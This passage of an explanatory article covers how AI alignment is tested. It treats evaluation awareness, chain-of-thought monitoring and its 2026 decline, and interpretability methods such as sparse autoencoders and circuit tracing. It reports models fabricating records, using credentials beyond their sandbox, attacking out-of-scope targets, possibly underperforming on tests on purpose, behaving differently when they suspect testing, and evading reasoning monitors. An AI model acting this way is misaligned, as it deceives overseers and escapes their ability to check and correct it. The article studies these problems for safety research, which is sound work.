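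Testers can also search for failures deliberately. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes auditor agents, AI systems that change a task, watch how the model responds and adapt their next attempt. They have caught models using other people's credentials and fabricating replacement records without telling the user. This kind of search finds rare failures much faster than random sampling. But when it finds nothing, the 3/n rule does not apply, because the trials were not chosen at random.

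### When a model recognises the test

All these methods rely on a model behaving in tests as it would elsewhere. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it, can make this false. Suppose a model always behaves well when it recognises a test, and it recognises a share q of them. Only the remaining (1 − q)n trials are informative, so the limit on the failure rate rises to 3/((1 − q)n). If q is one half, 20,000 clean runs provide only as much evidence as 10,000 unrecognised ones, and if q is 1 they provide none.

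Testers cannot simply apply this correction, because they don't know q. They can count how often a model writes that it suspects a test, but it may also recognise a test without mentioning it. The trials in which it doesn't recognise the test may also be those in which it has little to gain from misbehaving. Chances to seize money or computing power matter most in Amodei's argument, but they are hard to stage convincingly.

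Apollo found that Astra voiced awareness of being tested in 41.1 per cent of samples at its second-highest reasoning setting and 50.6 per cent at its highest. GPT-5.5, an earlier model, did so in 27.7 per cent of samples at the second-highest setting. Apollo had only three days for testing and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

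Tests built from real tasks arouse less suspicion in models, but still more than real use does. In the Codex replay, Astra's reasoning showed suspicion of being tested in 9.6 per cent of runs and Sol's in 2.8 per cent, compared with 0.76 per cent in the original conversations. When OpenAI excluded every task on which either model had voiced suspicion, Astra still received about 57 per cent fewer flags than Sol at the second-highest severity. Astra's advantage therefore doesn't depend on voiced suspicion, although unvoiced suspicion could still contribute to it.

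The evidence is mixed on whether models behave better when they recognise a test. OpenAI found that models which often reason about how someone will grade or monitor them respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models with better test scores still tended to do better in real use, so the tests remained useful for comparing models even where the test rates differed from those in real use.

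The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, had the same difficulty. It gave Astra hard cybersecurity problems in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside its assignment in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled out internet use more explicitly. It often considered that the environment might be simulated. If it attacked only because it had correctly judged the targets to be fake, the result is weak evidence about how it would treat real ones. But AISI notes that in earlier incidents, other companies' models wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before they overstepped. A model that attacks targets it believes are fake may therefore attack real ones by mistake.

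Anthropic reported a similar rise in November 2026, when it released Claude Mythos 5.2 and Claude Fable 5.2, two versions of one model with different safeguards. Both said they suspected they were being tested more often than any other recent Claude model did, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), and Anthropic says this makes their real-world behaviour harder to predict. Anthropic also looked for unvoiced awareness in the model's internals. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that 43 per cent of audit transcripts showed signs that awareness had shaped a choice the model made, compared with 36 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how far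 awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

Some of Anthropic's other results suggest that awareness doesn't fully explain good scores. In more than 1,800 scenarios with a deliberately weak sandbox (an enclosure meant to confine the model), Mythos 5.1 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 21 per cent and Opus 5.5 in 3.3 per cent. Their awareness scores differed by only one point, which is unlikely to explain a sixfold difference in conduct, though the comparison is rough because the two measures come from different tests.

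Bad scores can be ambiguous too. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz guesses that OpenAI's next model had mixed results on biology tests because it noticed it was being tested and held back. The scores alone could not refute this guess, because deliberate failure and lack of ability produce the same wrong answer. The reasoning that came before the answer might distinguish them.

### Reading the reasoning that a model writes

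A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can perform only a limited number of successive steps before it produces the next token. It can get past that limit by writing down an intermediate result and then reading it as part of its input. If a task needs more successive steps than the layers allow, the model has to do some of the work in this written reasoning, called the chain of thought, which a person or another model can read. If a task needs fewer steps, the model can work out the answer without writing them down.

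Developers can also leave the chain of thought out of the score during training, so that the model is not directly rewarded for making its reasoning look innocent. The chain of thought then has some of the independence that Amodei wants for a scan of a model's internals, and people can read it without understanding activations.

In July 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, AISI and other organisations, many of them competitors, published a joint position paper, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025). They argued that AI systems which think in human language offer a unique chance to catch an intention to misbehave by monitoring their chains of thought. They warned that this monitoring misses some misbehaviour and that the opportunity may be fragile. They recommended investing in such monitoring alongside existing safety methods, and asked developers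 to consider how their decisions affect monitorability, which is how well a monitor can identify what a model is doing, including whether it will cause harm.

Monitoring has a good record. OpenAI's Bowen Baker called it "pretty wildly successful" at catching models doing bad things, in an MIT Technology Review interview quoted by Futurism. Faithfulness experiments, which check whether the written reasoning reflects what produced an answer, provide more systematic evidence. Experimenters add a hint to a question and see whether the answers change. Suppose a model picks option B in 10 of 100 runs without the hint and in 70 of 100 with it. About 60 of those 70 answers then depend on the hint, although nobody can say which 60. If only 30 chains of thought mention the hint, at least 30 or so have left out a cause of the answer.

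Baker and his colleagues built such tests into a larger suite, described in *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan and colleagues, 2025). The suite has three kinds of test, in which a second model acts as the monitor. It has to work out whether a change such as a hint influenced the answer, which steps the model took to solve a problem, or whether the output has some property, such as cheating on a coding task. The score is the share of positive cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of negative cases it clears. A monitor that catches 80 per cent and clears 90 per cent scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. One that flags everything scores 1 × 0 = 0, and one that tosses a coin scores 0.25.

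On this measure, monitors that read the chain of thought did better than monitors that saw only actions, and longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor. Guan and colleagues concluded that frontier models were generally, though not perfectly, monitorable. In April 2026 they released most of the datasets, so outsiders can now run much of the suite (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*).

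### The decline during 2026

OpenAI later ran the suite on Astra and found a substantial fall in monitorability. At most lengths of reasoning, a monitor that read only the chain of thought scored lower on Astra than on Sol. The main cause was that Astra writes shorter reasoning, which is sometimes nearly or completely empty and often lacks the evidence a monitor needs. When OpenAI compared longer chains of thought matched for length, the gap largely closed on three of the tests but remained on two.

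One of those two tests used health questions. The experimenters added information that shifted Astra's answers, but its chain of thought gave what looked like an independent justification. Astra acknowledged the influence in its final answers more often than Sol did, so a monitor that read only the reasoning could miss that admission. Across the suite, Astra was also easier than Sol to monitor from actions alone. But monitors that had access to everything, as OpenAI's production system does, still scored lower on Astra than on Sol at most lengths.

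OpenAI found that Astra could also complete a much wider range of tasks than earlier models when prevented from reasoning in text, including tasks that demanded an immediate numerical answer. AISI's tests suggest that its time horizon without a chain of thought (the length of task it can manage, measured in human working time) may have grown about tenfold. OpenAI doesn't plan to offer customers a no-reasoning setting, but the result still matters because a model that doesn't need to write out a step may leave it out of its written reasoning.

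The third change concerns controllability, a model's ability to follow instructions about its own chain of thought. A test might ask it to solve a genetics problem without writing the word "chromosome" in its reasoning. Low scores are reassuring, since a model that cannot shape its reasoning on request probably cannot disguise it either. In March 2026 the scores were very low. GPT-5.4 Thinking succeeded 0.3 per cent of the time when its reasoning ran to 10,000 characters, according to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*. GPT-5.2 was told not to write "XOR" but did, noted that it had done so, and then used the word four more times.

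Six months later, Astra succeeded in 60.9 per cent of cases where its reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, compared with 16.1 per cent for Sol and 1.7 per cent for GPT-5.5 Thinking. These figures are not comparable with the one for GPT-5.4, because longer reasoning is harder to control, but the rise from GPT-5.5 to Astra is large. In the March study, reinforcement learning had cut controllability by more than a factor of ten, but Astra's controllability increased during reinforcement learning. OpenAI is fairly confident that it did not put significant direct pressure on the reasoning by grading it, and is still investigating the cause. Developers may therefore lose monitorability even if they do not grade the chain of thought.

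None of this shows that Astra conceals its intentions in ordinary use. Much of the worrying evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors, and OpenAI's other tests found Astra more likely than Sol to respect security and safety restrictions. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra can hide the reasoning it needs for a task inside text about something else. OpenAI therefore infers that the risk may be largely confined to misbehaviour that requires no written reasoning. This is only partly reassuring, because the set of tasks that require none has been growing.

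In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle* (2026) reported that models can do more without a chain of thought when their initial training makes them better at predicting text, and that some architecture changes have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text produced by other models can give models more control over what they write in their reasoning. The researchers call both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as developers scale them up. Inc. Russia reports that, in some of the study's tests, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at avoiding monitors. The evidence that models can do more without written reasoning is therefore a stronger reason for concern than the evidence that they can control what they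 write.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) came out a week later. In the summary that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI says that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra and was better at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. Mowshowitz thinks such monitoring will soon have little value where it matters, if it has any left, but he acknowledges that for now, monitors that see both reasoning and actions can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

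The decline matters most for misbehaviour that looks like ordinary work. OpenAI expects that a monitor could detect many highly destructive actions without reading the model's reasoning, so premise 2 is weak for those actions. It is much stronger for a model that does deliberately poor safety research, because the actions look like honest mistakes and only the reasoning, or the activations behind it, could show that they were deliberate. If models write down less of that reasoning, detection will depend more on tools that can read a model's unwritten thoughts.

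### What it would take to preserve written reasoning

Cost explains part of the decline. Longer reasoning is usually easier to monitor, so a developer can sometimes make monitoring easier by replacing a larger model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons at length. Inc. Russia reports that OpenAI has found such pairs with similar results, but that the smaller model needs more computing power to achieve them. A company that answers millions of requests therefore has a strong reason to choose the larger model, and customers who want quick replies would probably prefer it too.

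Further training can also recover some of what a model has lost. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe a training stage that rewards a chain of thought C for being informative about the model's output Y. Their measure is mutual information:

I(C; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | C)

Here H(Y) is the uncertainty about the output before anyone reads the reasoning, and H(Y | C) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. If a model is equally likely to comply or refuse, H(Y) is 1 bit. If someone who reads its reasoning can correctly predict which it will do nine times in ten, H(Y | C) is about 0.47 bits, so reading the reasoning removes about 0.53 bits of uncertainty.

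The method uses no monitor during training, so it avoids teaching a model to satisfy one. Bakker and Anwar tried it on three models whose reasoning had become less monitorable after other training, and monitorability improved in all three. In models with undamaged reasoning, it helped monitors predict unsafe responses. But reasoning can predict an answer without revealing its real cause. Astra's justifications for its health answers might score well on this measure while leaving out the information that influenced them. The results also come from models that researchers had deliberately altered, so they don't yet show that the method would reverse a decline like Astra's.

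OpenAI says it will accept further loss of monitoring only up to a certain limit, unless it has new ways to show that a model's alignment carries over to unfamiliar situations. It is looking for ways to reverse the rise in controllability in future training runs and is studying monitors that read activations instead of text. OpenAI says there is "real uncertainty" about whether these efforts will preserve its confidence in monitoring as models become more capable.

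## Breaking a model's activity into features and circuits

A monitor that reads activations instead of text is useful only if somebody knows what the activations represent. Single neurons are the natural place to start. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) describes an ideal image classifier in which each neuron responds to one visual property, such as the colour red or a dog's snout. Some neurons in real networks come close to this, but very few in language models seem to. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things, such as legal citations, Korean text and recipes. Because activity in such a neuron could indicate any of these, a list of the neurons active during a refusal would explain little about the refusal.

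Until 2025, the dominant approach in mechanistic interpretability assumed that a model contains meaningful units that don't correspond to its individual neurons. Researchers tried to find these units, called features, and trace how they combine into circuits, which are sets of connected features that together carry out a step or a task. Nobody had a firm definition of a feature. Elhage and colleagues used a working definition of a feature as a property of the input to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote its own neuron, and admitted that this was slightly circular.

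### Three features in two dimensions

The superposition hypothesis offers an explanation for polysemantic neurons. It holds that a model stores more features than it has neurons by letting them overlap. The smallest example has a stream of two numbers and three features, whose directions point 120 degrees apart:

p = (1, 0)

q = (−0.5, 0.87)

r = (−0.5, −0.87)

To read a feature, the model takes the dot product of the stream and the feature's direction, which means multiplying them position by position and adding the results. Each direction has a dot product of 1 with itself and −0.5 with each of the others. If only the first feature is active, with strength 1, the stream holds (1, 0) and the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The last two are interference, because those features are absent and should read zero. A neuron that replaces negative readings with zero removes the interference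 and leaves 1, 0 and 0.

This works because only one feature is active. If the first two are active together, the stream holds (0.5, 0.87) and the readings after the threshold are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, which show the right features but at half their strength. If all three are active, they cancel out and the stream holds (0, 0), the same as when none is active. The arrangement therefore suits features that are rarely active. If each is active on 1 per cent of tokens, independently of the others, two or more are active together on only about 1 per cent of the tokens where any is active. If each is active on half of all tokens, that share rises to 57 per cent.

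Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to see whether gradient descent would find arrangements like this. They gave a network five features to store in two dimensions. When the features were often active, the network stored only the two most important, each in its own dimension. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored four of them in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five, spaced like the corners of a pentagon.

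Real streams have room for far more features. A space with n dimensions has only n directions at exact right angles to one another, but the number of directions at almost right angles grows exponentially with n. A large model could therefore hold many more features than it has neurons, with little interference between any two. It is harder to establish whether real models do this, and Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear what to generalise from their toy networks. Barez and colleagues add that the existence of polysemantic neurons is not enough to show that superposition causes them, and later work has challenged the superposition hypothesis more directly.

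### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

If a stream is the sum of a few feature directions, researchers have to infer those directions from the streams alone. Their main tool has been the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few features. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) describes the version Anthropic used.

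The SAE has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder takes a stream x and computes an activation for each of a large number of candidate features, usually many more than there are numbers in x:

fᵢ = max(0, eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the direction that the encoder uses to read feature i, and bᵢ is an offset that sets the threshold. The decoder then tries to rebuild the stream by adding up one direction dᵢ per feature, scaled by that feature's activation, along with a constant b₀:

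x̂ = b₀ + Σ fᵢdᵢ

Training adjusts all these numbers to make the following loss as small as possible:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the real stream and the rebuilt one. The second is a penalty for using features, weighted by λ. The penalty includes the length of each decoder direction, ‖dᵢ‖, because otherwise the SAE could avoid it without using fewer features, by shrinking its activations and lengthening the directions to compensate.

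The triangle of features shows why the penalty is needed. Activations of 1, 0 and 0 rebuild the stream (1, 0) perfectly, but so do activations of 2, 1 and 1, because 2p + q + r is also (1, 0). The penalty is λ in the first case and 4λ in the second, so training favours the first, which uses only one feature. The penalty also makes activations slightly too small. With λ at 0.1, the best activation for the first feature is 0.95 instead of 1, because the reduction lowers the penalty by 0.005 and adds an error of only 0.0025. Some newer designs drop the penalty and keep only a fixed number of the largest activations.

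A trained SAE provides numbered features without labels. To label a feature, a person or another AI model reads the passages on which the feature was most active and describes what they have in common. Templeton and colleagues checked the labels of selected features by having Claude 3 Opus rate how well each of about a thousand passages matched the label. They also steered the model being studied with individual features to see whether its behaviour changed in a way that fitted the label.

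The best-known feature that Templeton and colleagues found responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge and also to pictures of it, although they had trained the SAE only on text. Anthropic briefly let the public talk to Golden Gate Claude, a version of the model with this feature turned up, which kept mentioning the bridge in unrelated answers. A critical post, *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity*, warns that labels like "Golden Gate Bridge" give a false sense of security, because the feature is usually active on text that has nothing to do with the bridge. Templeton and colleagues themselves found that it responded more weakly to other bridges and tourist attractions. A label based on a feature's strongest activations can therefore misdescribe most of its activity.

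### Thirty million features, or twelve

Until 2024, researchers had mostly tried SAEs on small models, and Anthropic's earlier work had used a model with a single layer. Nobody knew whether the method would work on a commercial model. In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues reported that it did. They trained three SAEs, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on residual stream activity from the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's medium-sized model at the time.

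Amodei's 2025 essay repeats the claim that Anthropic found over 30 million features, a figure that comes from the largest SAE. However, 65 per cent of that SAE's features were "dead", meaning they were never active in a sample of ten million tokens. That leaves about 12 million, although a few of the dead ones may respond to something extremely rare. Amodei estimates that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. If so, the SAE had found about 1 per cent of them, or 3 per cent counting the dead features.

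On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token. The SAEs' reconstructions explained at least 65 per cent of the variance in the streams, leaving up to 35 per cent unexplained.

Some of the features seemed relevant to safety, responding to security flaws in code, dangerous requests, deception and power-seeking. Templeton and colleagues cautioned against reading much into their existence, because a model can represent lying without lying itself. A model trained on novels, for example, needs some way to represent a lying character. For the kind of scan Amodei wants, researchers would also have to show that a deception feature is active when the model itself is deceiving someone, not just when deception is the topic of conversation.

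### Tracing a circuit

A list of active features does not show which of them produced the answer, or how. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, March 2025) describes a method for finding this out one prompt at a time.

The researchers first build a replacement model. They train a cross-layer transcoder to imitate the MLPs, whereas an SAE reconstructs activations at one point in the model. Each transcoder feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the reconstructed MLP output at that layer and every later one. Replacing the MLPs with these features produces a model that does roughly the same job with parts that are easier to interpret. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active per token, and its reconstruction error averaged 21.7 per cent. For a small test model with 18 layers, the replacement's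 most likely next token matched the original's on half of a varied set of prompts. This set left out the easiest cases, because the researchers excluded prompts on which the original model was very confident, along with those it got wrong.

Because the copy agrees with the original half the time, it is a poor guide to any particular answer. For each prompt they study, Ameisen and colleagues therefore add error terms equal to the difference between the original's MLP outputs and the copy's. They also reuse the original's attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on each earlier one, and hold them fixed. The corrected copy then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. The error terms guarantee this match, so it isn't evidence that the explanation is right, but they do show how much of the computation the features fail to capture.

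The next step is to draw an attribution graph. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the likely outputs. An edge from node s to node t has the weight

A(s → t) = aₛ · w(s → t)

where aₛ is the activation of s and w(s → t) is the strength of the connection. For example, a feature with activation 2 and a connection of 0.5 contributes 1 to its target. If another with activation 3 and a connection of −0.1 contributes −0.3, the target's total input is 0.7. The contributions add up exactly because the researchers have frozen the parts of the model that would otherwise make them depend on one another.

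Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. A pruning algorithm estimates how much each node influences the output, directly or through other nodes, and removes those with the least influence. This typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and reduces the share of behaviour that the graph explains by 20 per cent. Hundreds of nodes can still remain, so the researchers group those with similar roles by hand.

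The graph is a hypothesis about the original model, because it describes the replacement, which may work differently. To test it, the researchers suppress or boost groups of features in the original model and check whether other features and the output change as the graph predicts.

### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used the method on Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. In their introductory example, the model correctly answers "Austin" when completing a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. It might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

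The graph contained both routes. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to promote "Austin". A weaker shortcut led from Dallas to Austin directly. The researchers then intervened in the original model:

| Intervention | Result |
|---|---|
| Suppress the Dallas features | Texas features weaken, and the model names a different state's capital |
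| Suppress the features for the word "capital" | Features for naming a capital weaken, but Texas features hardly change |
| Suppress the features for naming a capital | The model completes the sentence with something other than a capital |
| Replace the Texas features with California features | The model answers "Sacramento" |

The California features came from a matching prompt about Oakland. The swap is the most convincing of these tests, because a model that had only memorised the link between Dallas and Austin would not be expected to answer "Sacramento". Similar swaps with places that are not American states sometimes needed a stronger intervention, perhaps because those places fit less naturally into the circuit.

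Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for roughly a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they had no formal test for what counted as satisfying. They also say that their published examples are successes, and that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Anthropic later released tools for building such graphs on open models. According to Neuronpedia, a website where people can explore features and graphs, researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind have replicated and extended the work. The method doesn't depend on Anthropic's private models, though outsiders still can't use it on them.

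### Problems with the parts, the labels and the checks

In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey and colleagues divide reverse engineering into three stages: splitting a network into parts, describing what the parts do, and checking the descriptions. They found open problems at every stage, and circuit tracing had difficulties with all three.

The method leaves some of the model's computation unexplained. Because Ameisen and colleagues fix the attention patterns, their graphs cannot explain why the model attends to one token and not another. On a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer "B" to a feature that marks the correct option, but it did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct. On a request for malware disguised with scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the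 researchers could not trace why the model refused. This is a problem for safety research, since people who try to get round a model's safeguards often use strange wording.

Features can also be too narrow. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. The transcoder had split what looks like one role among many specialised features, and larger transcoders made the splitting worse. Grouping features by hand avoids this problem, but it is laborious and relies on the researcher's judgement.

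The researchers could check their labels unusually thoroughly for arithmetic, because they could plot a feature's activity on all 10,000 possible sums of two numbers below 100. They found that they had made numerous mistakes when they relied on examples of text alone. For example, they had thought one feature stood for sums ending in 5, when it actually responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, a narrower set that excludes 7 + 8. Nobody can list every possible case of refusal or deception, so similar mistakes there would be much harder to catch.

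The interventions check the graphs only coarsely. Researchers usually change whole groups of features, and choose the range of layers where the change has the largest effect. When Ameisen and colleagues compared the two models more systematically, the effects of a change one layer later had a similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. The differences grew with each layer after that. The Dallas experiment supports the broad claim that the model used an intermediate step about Texas, but gives much less support to the detailed connections in the graph.

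### Simple probes did better

While Anthropic was building circuits from features, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether SAE features were useful for anything people already wanted to do. They published the results in March 2025. They chose to detect harmful intent in requests to Gemma 2, a model whose 9 billion weights Google has released. They thought a detector built from a few meaningful features would be less likely to rely on accidental patterns, and so would work better on unfamiliar requests.

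They trained detectors on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, including jailbreaks absent from the training data. Some of the harmless requests contained harmful text, such as a request only to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters. The baseline, an ordinary linear probe that scores the stream along a single direction, was nearly perfect even on the unfamiliar requests. A detector that used a single SAE feature could not even fit the training examples. One that used about 20 features fitted them and handled new requests of the same kind, but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Training the SAE further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

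The researchers also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction x̂ instead of the real stream x, so that it could use everything the SAE had preserved. On unfamiliar requests, this probe was also significantly worse than the one trained on x, so some information about harmful intent must have been in the part of x that the SAE failed to reconstruct.

The features had one use, which was to expose formatting differences between the harmful and harmless examples, such as prompts that ended in brackets, that a probe could have used as a shortcut. The team corrected these differences before the final tests. That may have helped the linear probes too, so the comparison may slightly understate the value of SAEs.

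A wider study, Kantamneni and Engels's *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), reached a similar conclusion. It tested SAE probes where detection is difficult because examples are few, one class is rare, labels are wrong or the data change between training and use. SAE probes beat other methods on some individual datasets, but the researchers found no way of adding them to a set of ordinary methods that consistently improved the results. In a post about the study, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they write that promising early results kept disappearing once they looked hard for a strong simple method to compare with. They add that newer SAEs with lower reconstruction loss were not clearly better at practical tasks, so reconstruction loss, which SAE designers were working to reduce, may have been a poor guide to usefulness.

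Smith and colleagues stopped prioritizing basic research on SAEs, and the DeepMind team later changed its strategy more broadly. In a discussion under their post, Anthropic researcher Sam Marks objected to how they interpreted the experiment. He argued that even a perfect SAE, with nothing missing and every feature understandable, might not beat a linear probe on this task. In his view, the experiment tested whether classifiers work better when they rely on a few concepts, which is not really a claim about SAEs. The DeepMind researchers replied that this experiment was not their only reason for changing course. They said that several other practical uses had failed, that flaws in SAEs kept appearing, and that good uses should have been easier to find if the method were as good as people had hoped.

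Marks is right that the task suited probes, because researchers had thousands of labelled examples of harmful intent. He thinks interpretability is most valuable where such examples are hard to obtain. For instance, it might be difficult to collect data that distinguish a model that says what it believes from one that says what its user believes. Deception, which worries Amodei, presents the same difficulty because nobody has a collection of confirmed natural cases. Another participant in the discussion doubted that the problem would often arise in practice if researchers put as much effort into creating data as into interpretability. The negative results are therefore strong evidence against using SAEs to detect things people can already label, but weaker evidence about whether SAEs can uncover things nobody has thought to look for.

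### Features that change with the training run

If SAEs found the units a model really uses, two SAEs trained on the same activations should learn much the same features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this with Pythia 160M, a small open model. They trained two SAEs with about 32,000 features each on the same data in the same order, changing only the seed, which determines the random numbers training starts from.

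The researchers then paired each feature in one SAE with a feature in the other, making the pairs as similar as possible overall. They did this once for the encoder directions and once for the decoder directions. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time. By this standard, only 42 per cent of the features were shared. With an SAE of about 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, a larger model from Meta, the figure was 30 per cent. The share of features without a counterpart fell only slowly as more SAEs were trained. With nine SAEs, about 35 per cent of the features in one still had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

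Some of the unshared features were understandable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted its activity well. A researcher who trained only one SAE could therefore miss many understandable features. Paulo and Belrose found more agreement between SAEs with an older kind of SAE and with longer training, but less with larger dictionaries of features. They conclude that an SAE offers one useful way to divide up activations, but not a complete list of what the model uses.

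A later paper, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), makes this instability look somewhat less serious. It reports that stable features carry most of the information needed to rebuild activations and predict the next token. Unstable features have little effect individually, and many respond to rare, superficial patterns in the text. As a group, though, they tend to occupy the same region of activation space from one run to the next.

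The triangle shows how this can happen. Suppose one run finds directions at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another finds them at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Each direction is 60 degrees from its nearest counterpart, a similarity of 0.5, so none would count as shared. Yet both sets describe the same plane, and either can rebuild any stream in it, so the two SAEs differ only in how they divide up the same information. They can help identify which region of activation space matters, but they don't provide a definite list of the model's concepts.

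Nobody knows the true features of a real model, so *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested four leading types of SAE on artificial activations built from known features. Three of the four recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features, while explaining about 71 per cent of the variance. This can happen when a few features account for most of the variance. If one feature in a hundred produced 70 per cent of it, an SAE that found only that feature would look successful by the usual measure while missing the other 99. Real activations may differ from artificial ones, so the SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet may not have done as badly. But the 65 per cent of variance they explained is little evidence that they found the right features.

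### Training models to be easier to read

All these methods try to untangle a model that has already been trained. An alternative is to train a model whose parts are less tangled from the start. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) by forcing most of a model's weights to be zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each part of the model and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few positions in the stream, which discourages the model from spreading one concept over many positions.

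The researchers trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing a program. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could perform it with every other part of the model fixed at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance, so the models did depend on it.

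One task was to close quoted text with the same kind of mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 connections, few enough for a person to follow. In an early layer, one neuron becomes active on any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Later, an attention step uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the text. The model then produces a double mark if the copied signal is positive and a single one if it is negative.

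Gao and colleagues also used a circuit to predict a mistake. Their model decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far and checking whether the average exceeds a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. After ten tokens, a simple list with one opening bracket averages 0.1 and a nested list with two averages 0.2, so the model closes both correctly. After forty tokens, the nested list's average has fallen to 0.05, so the model should wrongly close it with one bracket. The real model did fail on long nested lists in this way, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. This meets Sharkey and colleagues' strict definition of understanding, because knowledge of the mechanism predicted behaviour on new inputs.

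Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. Even at 100 times, the cluster that trained Olmo 3 in 56 days would need about 15 years to train a weight-sparse equivalent. Gao and colleagues also struggled to keep models readable beyond a few tens of millions of nonzero weights. They do not expect the method to produce frontier models, but they hope for a series of readable models up to the ability of GPT-3, which dates from 2020.

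Even in small models, circuits are not always as neat as the one for quotation marks. Six parts of the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and interpreting each circuit took a researcher roughly a day. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that more capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that no simple description can capture. That would be a problem for any method that aims to explain a model fully, regardless of computing power.

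Gao and colleagues have also tried to explain ordinary models by training a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change across, the ordinary model became much more likely to produce the other type. A similar experiment with colons at the ends of lines had a weaker effect. They suggest training this kind of sparse model only on a narrow but important subject, such as deception or refusal, which would take far less compute than explaining a whole frontier model.

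A follow-up paper, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), applies the idea to single weights. In an ordinary model, one weight can take part in many circuits and do something different in each, so it rarely has a meaning of its own. The researchers found that a substantial share of the nonzero weights in sparse models could be explained individually, far more than in the ordinary models used for comparison. Applying the same analysis to ordinary models would require an equally interpretable way of dividing up their weights, which nobody has found yet.

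## Whether single neurons can be read directly

Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, thinks ordinary models are already divided into readable parts, their neurons. If he is right, researchers can study a model as it is, without training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to untangle it and without the errors an SAE introduces. He set out this view in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, a long, informal essay published on 15 October 2026, which he calls a working hypothesis. One OpenAI employee whom Mowshowitz quotes thought people might remember the essay as a major moment in scientific history, but many interpretability researchers were much less enthusiastic.

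Cammarata helped produce the evidence he now disputes. He co-authored *Zoom In*, the 2020 paper that introduced the field's best-known polysemantic neuron, and in 2023 he started a project at OpenAI that could explain hardly any of the neurons in a language model.

### The neuron for cats and cars

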